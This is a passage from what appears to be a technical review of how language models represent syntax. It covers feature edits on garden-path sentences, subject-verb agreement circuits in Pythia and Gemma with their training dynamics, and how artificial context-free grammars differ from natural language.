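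### Ambiguous sentences in next-word models

Most of these experiments used BERT, which can use the whole sentence to determine its parse. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied two models that process text from left to right, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They used garden-path sentences, which first suggest a structure that turns out to be wrong. For example, in *After the politician signed the bill*, *the bill* is the object of *signed* if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if *was* comes next.

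Their method does not need a probe trained on annotated trees. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

```
state  ≈  constant + sum over k of  f_k × direction_k        with most f_k equal to 0
```

Pythia's dictionaries had 32,768 features each. Hanna and Mueller estimated which features most affected the choice between the two continuations and read examples of text that activated them. Many in the early layers only detected single words, such as *the*. Several in later layers tracked syntax. For example, one was active on subjects of embedded clauses, and another on words that could end a subordinate clause.

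They then changed these features directly. To make Pythia treat *the bill* as a subject, they set the subject features at *bill* to 2 and the object features to 0, and moved the end-of-clause features from *bill* to *signed*. Pythia then gave *was* a higher probability than the comma. The opposite kind of edit worked on sentences like *The guitarist knew the song*. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

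The end-of-clause features resemble the phrase boundaries of grammar-trained models, so changing them is the closest any experiment discussed here comes to moving such a boundary in a pretrained model. But Hanna and Mueller changed all three groups of features together, so the effect of changing the end-of-clause features alone is unknown.

The selected features also leave out much of the mechanism. A faithfulness score of 1 would mean that they alone reproduced Pythia's preference, but the scores were 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for the other.

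In ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active at the same time. A dynamic-programming parser would also keep both analyses, while a simple shift-reduce parser would commit to one. This does not show that Pythia fills in a table, because a model could weigh two possible roles for *the bill* without building a tree for either. Still, probes for the correct tree could not have shown that both readings were active.

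Gemma correctly answered 83 per cent of questions about one of these sentence types and 71 per cent about the other. Changing the same subject and object features had little effect on its answers, and the features that affected them most mainly promoted *yes* or *no*. A model may therefore use syntax to predict the next word but answer a question about the same sentence by other means.

Newer experiments have edited other syntactic preferences. Reading a sentence makes its structure more likely in the next one, so *gave the boy a book* makes *sent the girl a letter* more likely than *sent a letter to the girl*. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) extracts a vector that produces this effect and edits the part that encodes how strongly the verb favours one structure. This edit shifted the model's later preferences as predicted. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*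 (2025) studies how to steer Gemma-2 between *with*-phrases that describe a noun and those that describe an action.

Chen and Chin swapped the states of main verbs and measured the effect with a structural probe rather than by checking the predicted words. They reported the largest significant change among three neighbouring layers, which tends to make effects look bigger.

These experiments change a verb's preference, a noun's role or the attachment of one phrase. Replacing the parse of a whole sentence in a next-word model is harder, because the parse changes with every new word. Hanna and Mueller mention an earlier attempt by Eisape and colleagues, but object that its probe assumes a specific parsing mechanism that the model is unlikely to use.

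### Unnatural states and correlated features

An edited state may be unlike anything the model normally produces. If the first number in the AlterRep example usually lies between −2 and 2, raising it to 4 could cause behaviour that never occurs with real sentences. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push states outside their natural range. This can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the later layers respond. The researchers reduced the problem by adding a term to the intervention's training loss. Unusual states may also explain why the strongest edits by Tucker and colleagues (2022) made the question-answering model worse again.

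One reply is that general damage to a model's state should not cause such specific errors. AlterRep increased errors only when the two nouns differed in number. Tucker and colleagues similarly argue that their edits choose between two valid parses of an ambiguous sentence, whereas adversarial attacks make tiny changes to a network's input to push it towards a wrong answer. This reply is weaker against the nearest-noun explanation, because a state outside the normal range could also make a model fall back on a simple rule.

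Chen and Chin borrowed each state from another real sentence, which keeps the state itself natural. The combination may still be unnatural, because the borrowed state is placed among words that did not produce it.

Correlated features are a harder problem. Amini and colleagues argue that researchers often can't be sure that an edit changes only the intended property. Removing random directions is a weak control for this. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 41 random directions, accuracy fell by less than half a point, perhaps because most directions contain little that BERT uses. A stricter control would remove directions that contain just as much information about the word but nothing about the property. Carefully chosen training sentences, like those used for AlterRep, also help, but only with the correlations the researchers think of.

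Negative results need similar caution. Most of these methods find directions with a linear classifier, but the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so if an edit has no effect, the model may still be using the same information in a form the classifier missed.

### The same tests on grammar-trained models

The closest experiments on artificial languages use brackets and counting. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines two-layer networks with one attention head per layer. The researchers removed the directions in which probes found nesting depth and distance, and compared this with removing random directions. They also blocked attention to the last unmatched opening bracket.

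In a further test, the researchers ran the network on a corrupted string and restored the correct states one step at a time. Performance recovered completely once they restored the output of one attention layer. They conclude that what a probe can decode can differ from what the network uses, as in BERT.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes the main direction used by a probe for stack depth and compares the effect with that of removing random directions. The edited states go only to the output layer, so the experiment shows whether the final prediction depends on that direction, but not whether the network used stack depth earlier in its computation.

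Neither experiment changes a nonterminal. A bracket's type is visible in the input, but a grammar-trained model has to infer that some tokens form a nonterminal such as N8. None of the studies of CFG-trained models discussed here edits an inferred nonterminal, so the causal evidence is currently better for BERT than for the models with the clearest parse trees.

The test should be easier on an artificial grammar, because the rules give the exact probabilities that a changed phrase should produce. In cfg3f, for example, 3 1 1 and 3 3 1 both form an N8, while 2 2 1 forms an N7. All three phrases have three tokens and end in 1. In a string that contains 3 1 1, researchers could replace the model's state at the last token of that phrase with the state from an otherwise identical string that has 3 3 1 there. If later predictions depend only on the nonterminal, they should stay the same. Using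 the state from a string that has 2 2 1 instead should shift the predictions towards those that the grammar gives after an N7.

If neither replacement had any effect, the nonterminal stored at the boundary might be unused, or the network might be recomputing it from the first two tokens of the phrase. Replacing the states at all three positions would help distinguish these possibilities. The boundary state might matter less in the uniform-attention model, which mixes the states of many positions.

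## What mechanism does a pretrained model use for subject-verb agreement?

Researchers have traced the mechanism for subject-verb agreement in more detail than for any other part of English syntax. In a few pretrained models, they have found individual attention heads and neurons that carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position where the model predicts the verb. Carrying this information is a much smaller task than parsing a sentence, and it is still unclear how the models identify the subject.

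### Why agreement became the standard test

In *The key to the cabinets is rusty*, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose *are*. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) builds a test on such sentences. It calls *cabinets* an attractor, because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Any number of words can come between subject and verb, so a model can't solve every case by looking back a fixed distance. The test is easy to run on a language model, since it only requires comparing the probabilities of two verb forms.

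In an early study, Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the number of verbs in Wikipedia sentences. Its error rate was only 0.83 per cent, but a version that received only the nouns was still right about 95 per cent of the time, so most sentences hardly test syntax. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning a noun that differs in number from the subject, the error rate rose to about 6 per cent for the full network and to 40 per cent or more for the noun-only version. Networks trained to predict the next word did much worse. A large language model from Google chose the wrong verb form in 28.5 per cent of sentences with one attractor. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reports that later LSTM language models did well in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, but still had difficulty with rarer sentences such as *The farmer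 that the parents love swims*.

### Measuring what a component contributes

Yao and colleagues, whose finding that agreement moves between heads came up earlier, studied Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. Yao and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as *The key to the cabinet* and *The keys to the cabinet*. Their basic measure is the agreement gap G:

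```
G            =  average over pairs of  log( p(is) / p(are) )

necessity    =  ( G_first − G_averaged )  /  G_first
sufficiency  =  ( G_first − G_swapped )   /  ( G_first − G_second )
```

Here *is* stands for the verb that fits the first sentence and *are* for the one that fits the second. G_first and G_second are the gaps when the model processes the first and second sentences normally. The other two gaps are measured on the first sentence with one component's output replaced. The replacement is the component's average output over many sentences for G_averaged, and its output on the second sentence for G_swapped.

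In the finished Pythia-1B, the gap is normally 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Averaging the output of head 7 in layer 13 lowers the gap to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 2.33/3.48, or 67 per cent. Swapping the head's output lowers the gap to −1.25, which makes the wrong verb more probable. The gap for the second sentence is −3.48, so the head's sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68 per cent.

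This effect is far larger than the one Timkey and Linzen got from GPT-2's subject-verb heads. One likely reason is that earlier researchers had chosen the GPT-2 heads by where they attend, while Yao and colleagues chose theirs by their effect on the verb.

### Stable behaviour, changing circuit

Pythia models train for 143,000 steps. At step 512, every model still preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, the typical Pythia-410M got both sentences of a pair right 96.9 per cent of the time, and Pythia-1B did so 99.0 per cent of the time. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 91.7 and 94.8 per cent.

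Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, looked more closely at the early training steps in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The models first favoured whichever verb form was more frequent, such as *is* over *are*. Then they began to match the verb to the noun just before it, so their accuracy temporarily fell on sentences with openings like *The key to the cabinets*. They improved on all types of sentence only after that. Average accuracy shows little of this because the gains and losses partly cancel out.

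Once agreement had settled, the components behind it kept changing. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons (the individual units of the feedforward networks) by their apparent contribution at the subject noun. They then estimated how many of the top neurons it took to reach 50 per cent on both necessity and sufficiency. For Pythia-1B, the table gives that number along with the scores of the three main heads, each the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency:

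| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Layer 15, head 7 (%) | 49 | 51 | 43 | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Layer 15, head 2 (%) | 31 | 24 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Layer 13, head 7 (%) | under 4 | 12 | 22 | 41 | 55 | 67 |

The neurons were more stable than the heads. Of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set, but by then their information reached the verb mainly through a different head.

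The smaller models changed in similar ways. In the eight Pythia-410M runs that trained smoothly, the number of neurons needed for agreement fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end of training. The other two runs had sudden spikes in their loss. One of these could still make verbs agree, but none of the 12 neurons it needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 it needed at the end. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs.

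In Pythia-1B, the switch seems to have changed how the heads affect the verb's probability, as well as their location. The heads used before the switch were in layer 15, the last layer. In Pythia's design, the output of a head there cannot reach any more neurons, so those heads must have acted on the probability directly. The output of a head in layer 13 can still pass through the neurons of layers 14 and 15, and the final circuit uses some of those neurons.

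### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a small circuit, partly by hand, for the fully trained Pythia-1B. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to the subject noun, attention head 7 of layer 13 carries the noun's grammatical number to the last word before the verb, and eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the verb's probability. The circuit is 78 per cent necessary and 83 per cent sufficient. Using all the neurons at those places, about 6,000 times as many, raises these scores only to 83 and 88 per cent.

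The ten early neurons detect plurals. One in layer 5 averages 3.31 on plural nouns and −0.10 on singular nouns, and the singular average is about the same as its average on words that are not nouns. Singular therefore seems to be the default. Of the eight late neurons, three promote the correct verb and five work against it. Averaging out those five raised the agreement gap by about 25 per cent.

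The head's output before its final projection is a 256-dimensional vector, but little of it is needed for agreement. Yao and colleagues trained a method to find a single direction that carries grammatical number. They then set the vector's component along that direction to its average, rather than to zero as in amnesic probing. This gave a necessity of 71 per cent, slightly more than altering the whole vector. Averaging the other 255 dimensions instead barely affected agreement.

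The researchers found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, but it also worked on others:

| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78 | 83 |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86 | 89 |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76 | 80 |
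| Nothing in between | The guard | 67 | 78 |
| Wikipedia text | The origins of Imagism | 73 | 82 |

The Wikipedia results come from 80 real sentence openings, for which the researchers wrote counterparts with the opposite grammatical number. The circuit also worked with new subjects and new verbs. But its sufficiency dropped to 42 per cent when an adverb came before the verb, as in *The guard near the doctors often*. The model itself still strongly preferred the right verb, so other components must help in such sentences.

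Yao and colleagues suggest that the late neurons may only work immediately after a noun phrase. In their relative-clause results, however, the circuit still works after *The guard that the doctor liked*, which ends in a verb. In all the successful cases, the whole subject phrase could end at that point. The late neurons may therefore respond to the end of the subject rather than to a noun, or adverbs may disrupt them for some other reason.

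### Agreement in other models and languages

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) found a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2B. One head, which is also head 7 of layer 13, adds the subject's number to the state along a single direction. A neuron in the same layer then promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular ones when it is negative.

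The direction they found with English sentences also works in Spanish. Adding it to the head's output changed the predicted Spanish verbs from singular to plural, subtracting it did the reverse, and the other likely words stayed mostly the same. They found comparable heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed only the plural predictions.

The main Gemma head attends broadly over the sentence, while a less influential head focuses on the subject noun. A search for syntax heads looks for the strongest attention link, so it would probably have picked the less influential head.

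*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) extends the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. It found that models use similar heads for languages whose verbs change with the subject, and that English resembles these languages most in the third person singular, where its verbs change too. But in its prompts, the model is given a verb and a pronoun and only has to conjugate the verb. It never has to work out which noun is the subject, so the overlap concerns the handling of person and number rather than syntax.

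In some models, the mechanism depends on the sentence. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) changed individual neurons in GPT-2 and found two patterns of neurons important for agreement. One pattern appeared only when the subject was next to the verb. Putting one or two adverbs between them strengthened GPT-2's preference for the correct verb form, while a phrase containing another noun weakened it, so distance alone does not explain the weaker preference.

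*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. It identifies an 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M for agreement across a relative clause. The circuit has two pathways. One detects the subject's number and directly promotes matching verbs. The other uses features that detect the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause, and carries information about the subject's number to the end of the clause.

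Keeping this circuit and averaging out the rest of the model from layer 2 up preserved 21 per cent of the model's preference. That is much lower than the 83 per cent sufficiency in Pythia-1B, but the sufficiency test leaves the rest of the model running, so a small circuit can score well while depending on many components outside it.

### What picks out the subject?

The ten early neurons in Pythia-1B do not seem to select the subject. Yao and colleagues measured the neurons' responses to single nouns after *The*, with no surrounding sentence, so a plural noun alone is enough to make them respond. They would presumably respond to *doctors* in *near the doctors* as well. The model must therefore select the subject later, most likely through how the layer-13 head distributes its attention.

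The scores show that the subject's number affects the model's choice of verb form, but they don't measure how the model selects the subject's number over the attractor's. Both sentences in a pair have the same attractor, and the researchers change the neurons at a position they already know to be the subject.

The sentences themselves rule out some shortcuts. Here is the verb that four simple rules would choose:

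| Opening | Correct | Nearest noun | Any plural noun | First noun | First noun outside a prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | is | are | are | is | is |
| At the office, the guards near the doctor | are | is | are | is | are |
| The guards that the doctor liked | are | is | are | are | are |
| The guards that the doctor | is | is | are | are | are |
| The guards that the doctor near the pilots | is | are | are | are | are |

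The tests of Pythia-1B include sentences like the first three but none like the final two, and only the last rule gets all of the first three right. The relative-clause tests are especially easy because the other noun is always singular, so choosing a plural verb whenever there is a plural noun would pass all of them. The Wikipedia examples don't help either, since every original opening starts with *The* and a phrase whose main noun is the subject.

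Adding the nearest-noun rule for subjects right next to their verbs would also cover the fourth row. This would fit the evidence for separate mechanisms in GPT-2, and Marks and colleagues also found that agreement inside a relative clause shares fewer components with agreement across one. But the combination would still fail on the last row, where the embedded subject *doctor* has its own prepositional phrase. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes tests from 2022 in which transformers were nearly perfect on short nested sentences but fell below chance when a three-word phrase separated the embedded subject from its verb. We would expect this result from such shortcuts, but it is weak evidence about newer models, and the review notes that the researchers did not prompt the models they tested.

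There are some signs of structure too. At the end of training, the layer-13 head in Pythia-1B also gets the subject's number from the preposition, with about half the effect of its link to the subject itself. In Gemma 2B, some information about the subject's number reaches the word *that* at the start of a relative clause. These results and the features in Pythia-70M that detect the start of a phrase suggest that the words introducing a modifier help preserve the number of the noun before it. However, a model could learn this from words like *near* and *that* without identifying where the modifier ends.

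The evidence is stronger for LSTMs, an older kind of network. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) found two units that carry number over long distances, and a separate unit that tracks whether an embedded phrase stands between the subject and the verb. This separate unit is strongly connected to the number units, so it could control when they keep or release their information. The AlterRep edits suggest that BERT also uses clause boundaries in agreement, but nobody has traced a comparable control signal into the number head of Pythia-1B or Gemma. The evidence so far suggests that pretrained models use a better method than matching the verb to the nearest noun, though that method may not involve a parse.

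### Carrying one number or storing a chart

Suppose we split the toy grammar's noun phrases into singular and plural ones. After *The keys to the cabinet*, a dynamic-programming parser and a number-carrying circuit would hold quite different information:

```
entries in the parser's chart                   what the circuit carries
singular NP    the cabinet                      plural
PP             to the cabinet
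plural NP      The keys
plural NP      The keys to the cabinet
```

The chart and the circuit both lead to *are*. The chart also records which words form the subject, and the parser can combine those phrases with later ones. The circuit has to find *keys* somehow, but it can then discard everything except the word's grammatical number. Agreement is therefore a poor test of whether a model stores phrases.

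A transformer may need only a simple mechanism for agreement. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer trained only on agreement sentences made from templates. It was over 99 per cent accurate with up to three attractors. In three of four training runs, blocking the link from the verb position to the subject in the second layer cut accuracy to about 50 per cent. Information about the hierarchy could be decoded from the network's states, but removing it had little effect on accuracy.

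Still, the circuit in Pythia-1B resembles the grammar-trained models in one way. To predict the verb after *The keys to the cabinet*, its head moves information from *keys* to *cabinet*. *Keys* and *cabinet* are the last words of two adjacent phrases, so a boundary-linking head would make the same link. If Pythia-1B stores the whole subject's grammatical number at the subject's last word, as grammar-trained models store nonterminals, the number should remain available there for later words.

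Researchers could check this using the sentences with adverbs. In *The guards near the doctor often*, they could replace the state at *doctor* with the one from *The guard near the doctor* and see whether the verb after *often* becomes singular. If it does, the model probably uses a number stored at the end of the phrase. Otherwise, *often* probably gets the number from elsewhere, such as *guards*. Even a singular verb would not prove that the model has a chart, because the state at *doctor* could store the number without storing the phrase.

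### How one checkpoint can mislead

Pythia-1B's agreement circuit changed during training, but its accuracy does not show this. Disabling the head that mattered most early in training would hardly affect agreement in the finished model, so a researcher who tested only that model could easily conclude that the head had never mattered.

A model can change which attention heads it uses without changing its algorithm. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied how Pythia models complete *When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to*. Different heads were involved at different points in training, but the model still identified the repeated name and copied the other one. Agreement in Pythia-1B may be similar, since number travels from the subject to the verb throughout training. But the final circuit also uses the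 preposition and two more layers of neurons, so at least some of the steps seem to be new.

The same caution applies to grammar-trained models, since the evidence for boundary-linking heads comes from fully trained ones. A network could use those heads early in training and later replace them, or develop them only after it predicts well. Measuring the boundary links at several checkpoints, in models trained from different seeds, would show which of these happens. Blocking the links at each checkpoint would show whether the network's predictions depend on them then.

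## How do artificial grammars differ from natural language in ways that matter here?

Grammar-trained networks provide the clearest evidence of parse trees, but researchers chose many of their grammars because they are hard to parse and easy to analyse. English differs from them in many ways, and each difference weakens a different finding. This table compares cfg3f, the hardest grammar in the cfg3 family, with two grammars that researchers derived from English text:

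| | cfg3f | Treebank grammar of Allen-Zhu and Li | Grammar of Jumelet and Zuidema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal symbols | 3 | 30 word classes | 54,497 words |
| Nonterminals | 16 | 14 | 718 |
| Rule probabilities | equal | unequal, without rare rules | unequal |
| String length | median 247 | average 28 | 6 to 25 |
| Can a phrase contain another of its own type? | no | yes | yes |

### Words and their meanings

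Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a larger vocabulary does not in itself make a grammar harder to learn. When they replaced each terminal symbol with a random word from a set, the original GPT-2 design still produced grammatical strings at least 98 per cent of the time, as long as no word belonged to two sets. When the sets overlapped, the rate fell to 70 to 75 per cent with 90 words but did not fall with 300. Such overlap is normal in English, where *open* can be a verb or an adjective.

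A more important difference is that the choice of a word in these experiments depends only on its class, while in English it also depends on the other words. For example, a guard is more likely than a cloud to open a door. Linguists call such tendencies selectional preferences. A pretrained model can use them to infer structure from meaning, a shortcut that some probing studies tried to exclude with nonsense sentences. A cfg3 network has no such shortcut because its symbols have no meaning.

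Jumelet and Zuidema measured how much predictive information a grammar leaves out, using perplexity. A perplexity of 64 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 64 equally likely words. Because they knew their grammar's rules, they could calculate the lowest perplexity that any model could reach on its text:

| | Masked prediction | Next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
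| Lowest possible on the grammar's text | 63.9 | 183.1 |
| Best network trained on the grammar's text | 71.1 | 192.8 |
| Same design trained on the original book sentences | 41.1 | 115.0 |

The networks in the last row were trained on only 500,000 sentences, compared with 7.5 million for those in the row above, yet they reached perplexities well below the lowest possible on the grammar's text. The original sentences contain cues that the grammar did not preserve, although Jumelet and Zuidema did not determine which ones.

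The lost cues may also affect where a network stores syntax. In Jumelet and Zuidema's DeBERTa network, a probe for word classes was about 90 per cent accurate from the third layer to the last. In BERT, this information becomes harder to decode in the upper layers. They think the difference arises because their generated text depends more on syntax. If so, we can infer little from finding a full parse tree in the last layer of a cfg3 network about where to look in a pretrained model, whose last layer also has to handle meaning.

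### Common and rare rules

All the rules for a cfg3 symbol are equally likely, so each appears very often in training. In 4.9 billion training tokens, each of the four rules for cfg3f's start symbol appears about five million times. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their results also hold for moderately unequal probabilities. They left out very rare rules because these require larger networks and longer training, and because a network that has not fully learned the rules is harder to analyse.

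Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, worked out what rare rules cost. Their grammars have fixed trees, and the rules at one level follow Zipf's law, a pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The network receives a string and has to name the symbol at the top of its tree. For rule number k, in order of frequency, they derived:

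```
probability of the rule       f_k  ∝  1 / k^(1+a)
examples needed to learn it        ≈  v × m^(L−1) / f_k
error after P examples             ∝  P^(−a/(1+a))      for large P
```

Here v is the number of symbols at each level, m is the number of rules per symbol and L is the number of levels. Learning a rule with probability 0.001 takes 100 times as many examples as learning one with probability 0.1. If a is 1, the network needs four times as much data to halve its error. If all the rules are equally probable, the error instead falls steeply once there are enough examples to learn them all. Experiments with convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs layer by layer, closely matched these predictions.

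Rare rules had less effect when the task was to predict the last token of a string. They changed the details of the learning curve, but the overall rate of improvement still depended on the grammar's hierarchy. This supports using grammars with equally probable rules to study how quickly language models learn. However, the near-perfect probe scores on cfg3 are still not a good guide to English, where a model may represent common constructions well and rare ones poorly.

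### Fixed levels and recursion

Each cfg3 nonterminal belongs to one level of the tree, while English phrase types can appear at any depth. An attention head can specialise in level-5 phrases of cfg3f because those phrases have their own symbols and a limited range of lengths. The finding that different heads handle different levels may therefore not carry over to English.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a less regular family, cfg9, in which some rules replace a symbol with one other symbol. This makes some branches of the tree effectively shorter than others. Their probe still recovered the trees, so the result does not require perfectly even branches. But each symbol still belonged to a fixed level, and Allen-Zhu and Li kept only grammars whose sample strings had a single parse.

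Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small transformers on grammars with genuine recursion. They divided each grammar into subgrammars, each consisting of the rules needed to expand a particular set of nonterminals. They proved that a model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the lowest possible, is the sum of the contributions from these subgrammars. Recursion multiplies the excess. For example, take a grammar with two rules:

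```
S → x              with probability p
S → ( S and S )    with probability 1 − p

excess loss  =  C / (2p − 1)        for p above 0.5
```

C is a constant, and the formula assumes that the model treats an S the same way wherever it occurs. The excess loss rises from 1.25C when p is 0.9 to 5C when p is 0.6, because the same small errors recur in every nested S.

In Schulz and colleagues' experiments, transformers improved on all the subgrammars at once, whereas networks in earlier work learned one level of a grammar after another. Schulz and colleagues point out that those networks were trained on grammars without recursion and predicted only the last token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, small phrases became decodable before large ones even though the networks predicted every token, but those grammars had no recursion either. Bottom-up learning may therefore result partly from using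 grammars with separate levels.

### How deep the nesting goes

In the same study, Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on nested brackets until its average loss was very low, then gave it unusually long inputs. Some inputs added more bracket pairs side by side, while others nested brackets more and more deeply. The correct probabilities for the next token were the same in every case. The model's error stayed low as the side-by-side inputs got longer, but it rose as the nesting got deeper. Putting other material in front made little difference, even when it was ungrammatical.

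They found a similar pattern in a very small test of GPT-5.1 Instant, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. It solved all five long arithmetic expressions with little nesting, but only two of five with seven levels of nesting. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version that reasons before answering, solved every expression. Arithmetic also requires calculation, so the errors may not come from parsing. The bracket experiment is better evidence that a network can predict typical strings well without fully learning a recursive rule.

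Natural text rarely requires a model to track deep nesting. The hardest kind of nesting is centre-embedding, where a clause has parts of a larger clause on both sides. *The keys that the guard who left early dropped are rusty* has two levels of it. *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (Karlsson, 2007) analysed 119 examples with more than one level, from seven European languages. The deepest examples had three levels and all came from writing, while speech had almost no multiple embedding. A larger collection might contain deeper examples, but they would still be extremely rare.

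A language model could therefore predict nearly all natural text with a method that fails beyond three levels. We cannot determine from the cfg3 results whether a model has such a limit, because every cfg3 tree has the same depth. Success on cfg3 shows that a transformer can combine phrases across six levels of rules, but not that it would apply a rule to its own output indefinitely.

### An English grammar that is easy to learn

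Allen-Zhu and Li compared English with cfg3. They extracted a grammar from the Penn Treebank, removed the rules that occurred fewer than 50 times, and used word classes rather than words as terminal symbols. The resulting grammar had 156 rules, and its strings averaged 28 tokens. After training, a two-layer GPT-2 with 135,000 parameters produced grammatical strings about 95 per cent of the time. With 1.3 million parameters, accuracy reached 99 per cent. Networks of these sizes could not learn cfg3f.

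Short strings are part of the reason. Another is that English word classes reveal a lot about the phrases they belong to. Allen-Zhu and Li note that in the treebank grammar, an adverb followed by an adjective must form an adjective phrase, as in *very rusty*, so a parser can build that phrase immediately. In cfg3f, a parser often can't do this because of local ambiguity.

Their example slightly understates how hard English is. In *The keys are often rusty*, the adverb *often* modifies the whole predicate, so *often rusty* is not a phrase. The experiment also leaves out all the rare constructions and the difficulty of assigning a word to its class. Producing a grammatical string is a fairly lenient test too, since the treebank grammar has up to 65 rules for a single symbol and accepts many different strings. But the networks also did well on a stricter test, which measured the KL divergence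 between their next-token probabilities and the true ones. The divergence was below 0.01 for the smaller network and around 0.001 for the larger one.

If English puts less pressure on a model to parse, the cfg3 results show what a transformer can learn when it has little alternative, but not what it learns when simpler methods work nearly as well. Cagnetta and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned a hierarchical grammar when a simpler explanation fitted the training data equally well. A language model might then learn to group nearby words and carry a few features, such as the subject's number, over longer distances. That would fit the probe results for pretrained models, which are good for short phrases and worse for long ones.

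An easy grammar may still lead a network to parse, because if the parse is easy to compute, building it may be the simplest way to predict the next word. Allen-Zhu and Li report only how well the treebank networks predict and generate strings. To help settle whether these networks parse, researchers could run the ancestor probe on them and compare their predictions with those of a model that uses only the last few word classes. If the simple model came nearly as close to the true probabilities, good prediction would not be evidence of parsing. If it did much worse, and the probe found complete trees in the small transformer, even the easy English grammar would seem to encourage parsing.

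### When there is no single right tree

The parse trees of natural sentences, unlike those of cfg3 strings, depend partly on the linguist's analysis. For example, some Dutch subordinate clauses put several nouns before their verbs, and by 1985 linguists had proposed at least four analyses of such clauses.

Such disagreements are one reason probe scores on English are hard to compare with those on cfg3. Jumelet and Zuidema avoid the disagreements by generating their own text, but some ambiguity remains. When they probed for word classes, they used the tree that generated each sentence and did not calculate which other trees the words allowed. A network that assigned reasonable probabilities to several trees would lose points whenever the one it rated most probable was not the original.

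### Crossing links in Swiss German

Context-free grammars cannot describe every pattern in human language. The standard example comes from Shieber (1985), in *Evidence against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*. In some Swiss German subordinate clauses, all the nouns come first and all the verbs follow in the same order:

```
mer   d'chind        em Hans    es huus       lönd   hälfe   aastriiche
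we    the children   Hans       the house     let    help    paint
      accusative     dative     accusative

"we let the children help Hans paint the house"
```

*The children* is the object of *let*, *Hans* of *help* and *the house* of *paint*, so the links between nouns and verbs cross. Each verb also determines the case of its object. *Hälfe* needs a dative, so the clause is ungrammatical if *Hans* is accusative.

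A context-free grammar can handle any number of nested pairs because a parser can keep the unmatched items on a stack and always match the one on top. This method fails for crossing pairs. Shieber considered clauses in which m accusative nouns and then n dative nouns come before m verbs that take the accusative and then n verbs that take the dative. When the parser reaches the first verb, the dative nouns are on top of the stack, so it cannot get to the accusative nouns below them. No context-free grammar can generate exactly these strings for unlimited m and n.

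Shieber's evidence came from interviews with four speakers, who judged 62 clauses and agreed on nearly all of them. His proof requires that clauses can be of unlimited length. If speakers allowed at most five levels of embedding, a context-free grammar would be enough. Shieber replies that the same reasoning would make every human language finite. This is a fair reply for a linguist describing the rules that speakers know, but it matters less when we ask what a neural network learned from a finite text. The cfg3 languages are also finite, since no string has more than 729 tokens.

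The pattern of links matters more here than the formal limit. A dynamic-programming parser for a context-free grammar stores phrases that occupy an unbroken stretch of words. *Em Hans* and *hälfe* belong together but have other words between them, so there is no single boundary where a network could store the completed pair. The account of boundary-linking heads would need changes for such clauses, though a transformer might handle them in another way because attention can link any two positions. The problem is minor for English, where crossing links are uncommon, but nearly all the evidence about pretrained models discussed so far comes from English. Shieber notes that a parser can process the Swiss German construction in time proportional to its length, so the construction does not prove that the language is hard to parse.

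### Does good prediction require inside-outside?

A mathematical argument might seem to bridge the gap between artificial grammars and pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues proved that the inside-outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible masked-prediction loss on text from a PCFG. To conclude from this that BERT runs the algorithm, we would need four premises:

1. On text generated by a PCFG, inside-outside gives the lowest possible loss.
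2. A PCFG generated the text that BERT learned from.
3. Training brought BERT to the lowest possible loss.
4. No other algorithm makes the same predictions.

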